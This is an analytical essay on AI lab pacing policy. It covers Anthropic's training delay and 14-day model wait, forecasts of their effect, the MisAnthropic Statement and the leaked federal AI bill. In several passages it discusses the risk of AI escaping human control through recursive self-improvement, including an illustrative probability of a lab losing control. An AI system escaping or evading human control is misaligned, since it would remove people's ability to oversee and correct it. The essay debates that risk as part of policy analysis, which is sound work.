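The delay is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument in February. If pausing alone lets the least careful developers set the pace, delaying alone for six weeks should do the same on a smaller scale. Anthropic could answer that it can manage a six-week delay but not an indefinite stop. That is plausible, but it means the company can sometimes slow down alone, and that the dispute is about how long it can do so.

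### How much time the measures would buy

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former OpenAI researchers who criticised the company over SB 1047. The group has a computer model of how quickly AI research speeds up as AI systems take over more of the work. It evaluates a policy by comparing when AI would reach certain milestones with and without that policy. The inputs are very uncertain, so the group reports medians across a wide range of outcomes.

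Assuming that the rest of Anthropic's research continued, they found that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect seems small because pretraining is only part of the work. While it waits, the company can still run smaller experiments, improve its existing models and find better training methods to use in January.

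The delay could still be useful if this estimate is right. Amodei said he wanted the time for security and alignment, and six weeks of better protection could matter even if dangerous capabilities arrived on nearly the same date. But the delay would not give governments the time they need to act.

The forecasters thought more of the 14-day wait, provided that labs used it throughout the period of rapid acceleration.

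| Measure | Effect on full automation of AI research | Effect on automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) looks instead at the arrival of superintelligence, and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

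Amodei wrote in his own essay that he hoped to gain a year or two, and these numbers can be judged against that hope. Even the 60-day wait he proposed for the law would gain only about four months. An agency could lengthen the wait, but Congress would first have to create one or choose an existing one.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the company's promise was extremely feeble. In September he had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the second figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He wants the race to stop altogether. The AI Futures Project also favours an early pause, which the United States would use to seek a deal with China. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would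 take many years, far longer than America's lead. If he is right, domestic pacing alone can't succeed, however carefully Congress writes the law.

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks powerful AI can be built safely. He welcomed a new hotline through which the US and Chinese governments can report AI incidents. The hotline could make a later agreement easier, but it doesn't limit anyone's research.

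### Who can check the promises, and who can withdraw them

| Step | Who can check it | Who can withdraw it | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | Outside reviewers; California's attorney general, if the company breaks its published framework | Anthropic, by publishing a new version | None; it removed a possible cost |
| Staff letter, July | Nobody, since it promised no action | Not applicable | Almost nothing |
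| Embedded evaluators, September | METR can tell the public what access it received | Anthropic | Staff time and some exposure of secrets |
| White House Accord, September | Auditors the companies hire; their own boards | Each company | Small where the teams already exist |
| Six-week training delay, November | Embedded evaluators, if Anthropic shows them the schedule | Anthropic, which may also extend it | Part of its lead over rivals |
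| 14-day wait, November | Embedded evaluators, if they can see how staff use new models | Anthropic | Two weeks' research use of each new model |

The training delay was probably the most commercially costly of the measures with a definite length. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Such a delay can hurt a company commercially while adding little safety, since customers notice when a product arrives six weeks late even if the underlying research has barely slowed.

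Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to the technology writer Michael Parekh, citing Reuters. One morning's price is weak evidence, because the shares had fallen the week before and investors may have liked something else in the essay. Some may have decided that a careful company was less likely to face a disaster or a hostile Congress. But if investors reward a delay, a strategic company has more reason to announce one, so the delay is weaker evidence of sincerity.

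The pause in general releases could cost Anthropic more, because it delays revenue from models the company has already paid to train. The cost depends on how long the filters take to improve, and Anthropic decides when they are good enough.

Anthropic also keeps a lot of discretion over the 14-day wait, which it calls an experiment. It decides which models advance the frontier and which research aims to improve capabilities rather than safety. The same work can do both, so the distinction is often unclear. An embedded evaluator could question those decisions, but METR cannot overrule them.

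### Should a lab leader decide the pace?

Five days after the first essay, Dave Karpf made a more basic objection in Tech Policy Press. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere and that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but argued that the head of a company should not design the system that restrains it, however good his intentions. He added that Anthropic was winning the race and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's stock market listing.

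Karpf also thought all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Like Gyges, he rejected the comparison with bank supervisors, who are backed by the government and the threat of heavy fines. Without that backing, he expected evaluators to become more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He predicted that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the lab employees working beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the lab.

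Part of this is unfair to Amodei. In the same essay he asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier lab, and in November he asked for governments to have the power to block models. Someone who wants the industry to regulate itself would not ask for either. METR refuses company money, which answers part of Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators.

The claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic fits some proposals better than others. A law requiring embedded evaluators would make competitors do what Anthropic already does. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would hold back the leading company while others caught up, but one that covered every lab equally might preserve the leader's position. Anthropic's interest therefore depends on details that Amodei has left open, and an advocate could learn a lot from which version the company's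 lobbyists support.

Karpf was right that Anthropic can revise its promises. In February it dropped its best-known one under competitive pressure that it had good reason to expect. His objection therefore counts more against the voluntary steps than against the proposed law, which Anthropic could not repeal on its own. But the company could still help to write that law. Karpf instead wanted existing regulators to act without waiting for the industry's proposals, and he cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thought the agency could be much more aggressive. That would avoid giving the labs a say in a new law. But regulators usually use such powers after a company has misled or harmed someone, and those powers would be of little use in setting a limit on self-improving AI.

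### Does good practice spread between labs?

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier by appealing to a "race to the top". He argues that if the company builds AI carefully and succeeds commercially, it can show that responsible practices are possible and put pressure on others to adopt them. Some of that pressure comes from competition for talent. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

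The evidence for this mechanism is mostly his own account, since outsiders don't see what candidates tell recruiters. The mechanism is plausible because a few thousand specialists are hard to replace. Brockman cancelled a second political donation partly because of a staff revolt, which shows that OpenAI's employees could influence their leaders. Mowshowitz reasonably cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much its safety practices mattered to them.

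Safety frameworks are the strongest example in Amodei's favor. OpenAI published one in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments had also been pressing for them. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write frameworks. Meta and xAI published theirs only in early 2025, around the deadline set in Seoul. Anthropic's framework probably gave governments a model to ask for, and their request then reached companies that had not followed Anthropic on their own.

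Safeguards against biological weapons are a less certain case. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make such a weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies had already planned to do so once their models reached a certain level of capability, which happened at about the same time. OpenAI might have done the same if Anthropic had never existed, though it would have been embarrassing to do less than a rival had done two months earlier.

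AI labs have been much less likely to copy each other's restraint. Anthropic says it had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, won the public's attention and set off the race anyway. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, and no competitor followed its example.

Retreats can spread too. After Anthropic added its October 2024 exception for rivals' conduct, Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its safeguards would protect society only if other companies adopted similar ones. In April OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, though it promised to publicly acknowledge any such change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The order doesn't prove that each company copied the last, since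 all three faced the same competition, but they all ended up with policies that made their caution depend on what other companies did.

So labs have more readily copied one another's documents and tests, which cost little compared with a training run, than anything that would put them behind their competitors. Embedded evaluators fall in between, because they are cheap but can expose secrets and embarrass the company. Amodei says the Accord advocated similar steps across the industry, but this overstates the similarity, because an auditor the company hires need not have anything like an employee's access. The six-week delay and the 14-day wait are a harder test of his theory, and it would be impressive if OpenAI or Google adopted either without a law.

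Amodei admits that the race to the top has a drawback even if good practices spread. He says the strategy works better for a company in the lead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's precautions are still far below what superintelligence would require, so other companies may copy them along with its speed. He also points out that, on Amodei's own account, a company can improve others' practices without being in the lead. To settle this, someone would have to estimate how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because Anthropic competes at the frontier, and compare that with the value of the practices it has spread. METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models twice as fast as before suggests that Anthropic is bringing dangerous AI forward by a growing amount.

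## The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". In 2023 the same non-profit had gathered signatures from the lab leaders, including Amodei, for its warning about extinction. The three-sentence statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using safety as a brand, weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It ends by asking people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

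About 430 people had signed by the evening of the listing, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and more than 1,000 had signed by 24 November. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion in the largest share sale of its kind, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center's own newsletter.

### The charges and the evidence

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's charge that Anthropic is racing, warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic does not hide the danger. Nolan reports that its prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks anyway. METR's November assessment also supports the claim that Anthropic is speeding up. The facts are mostly agreed, so the dispute is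 about whether Anthropic's conduct can be justified.

Nate Soares, one of the signatories, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he admits he isn't sure whether it can be right to build a deadly technology because you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he thinks anyone who does so has a duty to do everything in their power to change the circumstances. He complains that when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. Amodei's essays on slowing the frontier are the obvious reply to Soares. The second, which announced the training delay, came out 12 days after the statement.

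An example of the branding at issue came hours before trading began, when Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stressed the company's "safety-first" culture from the Nasdaq stage. Such branding is misleading only if it is false. The Future of Life Institute's index ranked Anthropic first among the labs, but with unimpressive grades, so Anthropic can fairly claim to be more careful than its rivals, but not to be safe. The institute's founder, Max Tegmark, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, signed the statement, which is consistent with those grades.

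Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US and also signed the statement, thinks Anthropic's brand is itself the harm. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she responds to people who often ask why she attacks Anthropic when other AI companies are worse. She calls Anthropic the "most insidious" because it has popularised the premature idea that superintelligence can be built safely, at least by Anthropic. Better safeguards could never answer this objection, because it grows stronger as the company becomes more careful.

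The charge about pledges refers to February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The Center for AI Safety had criticised such changes before. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further. The statement's claim that Anthropic did this "quietly" is unfair, because the company published the new policy and explained it in a blog post. Still, Anthropic was citing the same policy in its own defence in September. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes the policy as setting out when to slow development, and few readers would have guessed how narrow those conditions had become.

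### The leaked bill

The Center also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The company's amendments to SB 1047 are one possible example. A more recent one is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds to define a catastrophe. The word "imminent", which Anthropic had also wanted in SB 1047, matters more than the thresholds. A model that might help someone build a weapon in two years poses no imminent risk, but officials can't recall it once its developer has released it for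 anyone to download.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because courts could treat the narrow test as the limit of the government's powers. The critics he cited included Alex Bores, whom a network with ties to Anthropic had tried to elect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some advocates were "viscerally angry" and that within four days Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

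Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, explained that congressional offices had asked to see the company's existing proposals as a bill. He said the draft left out provisions Anthropic would like to see become law, partly because the ideas in Amodei's first essay were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, the bill is what it is asking for. Legislators would read it that way, and an office that wanted a tougher law would now have to explain why it was asking for more than the safety-minded lab did.

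However, Anthropic had also helped to fund a campaign for more regulation. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that it disagreed with those two companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, which suggests that Anthropic was more favorable to the idea than they were. The lobbying charge is the best supported of the four, but "self-serving" describes only some of what Anthropic has lobbied for.

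### A coalition with no common remedy

The signatories included safety researchers, open-source developers, AI ethicists and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Soares and Elmore signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. The economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, also signed, as did the head of the Authors Guild and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said the members "disagree on almost everything".

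Careful wording made this possible. The statement says that Anthropic *warns* of AI escaping human control, not that the signatories expect it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, could therefore sign it as an accusation of hypocrisy. People with opposite complaints about Anthropic could also accept the phrase "self-serving regulation". In August, Fortune (2026) reported David Sacks's complaint that Anthropic wanted rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply. Hashim's complaint was that its rules were too weak.

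Hendrycks had used the same method in 2023. It attracts famous names, but a legislator can't tell from the list which policies any of them would support. Many of the safety campaigners want a ban on recursive self-improvement, which is nearly the opposite of what Verdon wants.

Some signatories also had commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models that strict rules might limit. Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023, for a token salary and no shares. None of this makes the charges false, but Anthropic's critics deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the Center had "joined" the coalition, but according to its own newsletter, the Center had led the statement.

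### Coxon's resignation and the wider break

The split had been growing since early September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and he said his fears were not a "marketing stunt". Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development.

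Several people who still worked at the labs publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Hubinger considered today's models low risk and thought the company was trying its best, but said it was not clearly on track to make much more capable AI behave as intended. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) still rejected the idea that AI would exterminate humanity, but thought the fear might strengthen the movement against the AI companies.

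Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI a few days after Coxon's post. He gave reasons other than the post for writing it, and he had probably been working on it for some time. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention that began with Coxon and grew when the chief executives joined in. Coxon and the executives drew attention to the same danger, although Coxon was accusing the executives of causing it.

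On the day of the listing, around a hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them, according to Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) lists climate groups and democratic socialists among the organisers of a separate protest at the Nasdaq in New York, which had different concerns. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least four arrests and complaints about pension savings and military uses of Claude.

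Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps to set safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew thought it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful lab, because it may also be the most likely to build superintelligence first. To use invented numbers, if Anthropic has a 60% chance of being first and would then have a 10% chance of losing control, the chance of both happening is 6%. For a careless rival with a 10% chance of being first and a 30% chance of then losing control, it is only 3%. The world would not necessarily be safer without Anthropic, because the careless rival would then be more likely to be first.

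### Who stayed out, and why

Hendrycks claimed that some groups agreed with the statement in private but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. This is plausible, because many safety groups have such ties to Anthropic or its investors. But it is his account of private conversations, and as an organiser he has an obvious motive to believe that groups that refused to sign secretly agreed. The groups' replies to the Center would be much better evidence.

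Groups could also have had respectable reasons to decline. If an evaluator like METR declared Anthropic unsafe, it would prejudge its next assessment of the company. A group working on a bill might need votes from legislators who like Anthropic. Others may have thought it wrong to single out the lab with the highest safety grade, or disliked appearing beside accelerationists. The new statement's website doesn't list Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, the best-known scientists on the 2023 statement, among its prominent signatories. Hinton left Google to speak freely, so fear of damaging a relationship probably doesn't explain his absence, although the Center may not have asked him to sign.

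### Anthropic's reply and its defenders

After Coxon's resignation, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. A spokesperson later told Nolan that the company wanted a "race to the top" and remained true to its vision. Neither reply addresses the point about the draft bill, though Cimino's explanation and the promise to revise the bill partly address it.

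A month before the statement, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) defended the AI companies against the charge that their warnings are a trick to boost their share prices or capture regulation. It noted that the leaders' fears predate their companies, and cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. This is a good defence of Anthropic's sincerity, but it does little to answer the statement's charges, since a company can sincerely fear a technology and still race to build it or circulate a weak bill.

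Mowshowitz shows that an advocate can take a position between loyalty to Anthropic and a break with it. He called the draft bill unacceptable, but in *AI #192* (Mowshowitz 2026) he described Anthropic as "a frustrating company" whose actions often seem to conflict. Other critics think Anthropic focuses on the wrong problems. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that its safety policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do now. If Anthropic took her advice, it would move further from what Soares and Elmore want.

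### What research on radical flanks has found

Sociologists call the effect of a movement's radicals on its moderates the "radical flank effect". It is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if they discredit the whole movement. Herbert Haines made the idea well known in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), which tracked the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. As parts of the movement became more militant, moderate groups received much more money from foundations, companies and the federal government. Haines concluded that white elites were paying for an alternative to the radicals. His data can't rule out other explanations, such as growing sympathy for the cause.

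Experiments can isolate the effect better. In two experiments by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), 2,772 participants read about moderate and radical groups in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the radical group used tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory when they surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The change was small, and the survey had no control group.

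Radical tactics can also backfire. In six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protesters used more extreme tactics. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that had aims such as overthrowing a government. They found that an armed group fighting for the same cause did not, on average, make a nonviolent campaign more likely to succeed, and tended to reduce participation in it.

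So conflict seems most likely to help moderates when the public can tell the groups apart and nobody gets hurt. The MisAnthropic Statement was peaceful, but by Simpson's results it was too mild to make moderates look good by contrast, because its signatories only put their names on a website. It also made the groups harder to tell apart, because Nobel laureates signed alongside pause campaigners and accelerationists. If it helps moderates, it will probably do so as Haines described, by giving a powerful institution a reason to deal with them. A company accused of faking its concern for safety needs METR's good opinion more, and METR could use that to ask for fewer redactions.

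These studies mostly measured public support or funding, not how companies respond. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015), by contrast, followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009 and found that those activists repeatedly targeted tended to adopt defensive measures, such as reports and board committees on social responsibility. These measures then made the companies more receptive to later demands. This suggests pressure can work even when the first response is mostly for show, although Anthropic already had most such measures before the statement.

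### Should advocates attack the most sympathetic lab?

Other labs may decide that cooperation earns no credit if advocates attack Anthropic as fiercely as they would attack a lab that did nothing about safety. But if advocates don't criticize Anthropic, it can define safety as whatever it already does.

Suppose a lab could take ten precautions and its rivals take three. If advocates praise whichever lab takes the most, the lab can win the praise with four and has no reason to take a fifth. If they condemn every lab that takes fewer than ten, they treat a lab with four the same as a lab with three, so it has no reason to take the fourth. Advocates would do better to give credit for each precaution and name the missing ones. The Future of Life Institute's grades do roughly this, but the statement gives only a single verdict.

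The statement also makes no specific demands of Anthropic. It doesn't say what the company would have to do to change the signatories' minds, and some of them want opposite things. The criticism of the draft bill in October was much easier to act on because critics pointed to particular provisions, and Anthropic promised a revision within days. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed letting the government block models even before training. He may have been planning this anyway, since Cimino had said the company was still turning the ideas on pacing into policy. But the order of events is at least consistent with the criticism having worked.

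The signatories could reply that they wanted investors, recruits and the public to stop trusting Anthropic's brand, and weren't trying to persuade the company itself. That aim is coherent, and it matters most with recruits, because Amodei's "race to the top" depends on them. Rivals lose their reason to copy Anthropic's safety practices if recruits stop believing in those practices, but recruits who believe too easily let Anthropic keep its reputation without following them. Criticism that helps recruits check particular claims would avoid both problems.

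Some people who want no AI safety law will welcome the quarrel. Sacks could quote the statement against Anthropic the next time it supports a bill, without mentioning that many of the signatories want a stricter one. Advocates can limit this by saying which law they want whenever they criticize the company. Anthropic has promised a new draft of its own bill, which will give advocates an early chance to see what their October criticism achieved. If the draft still contains the word "imminent", the criticism changed less than it seemed to.
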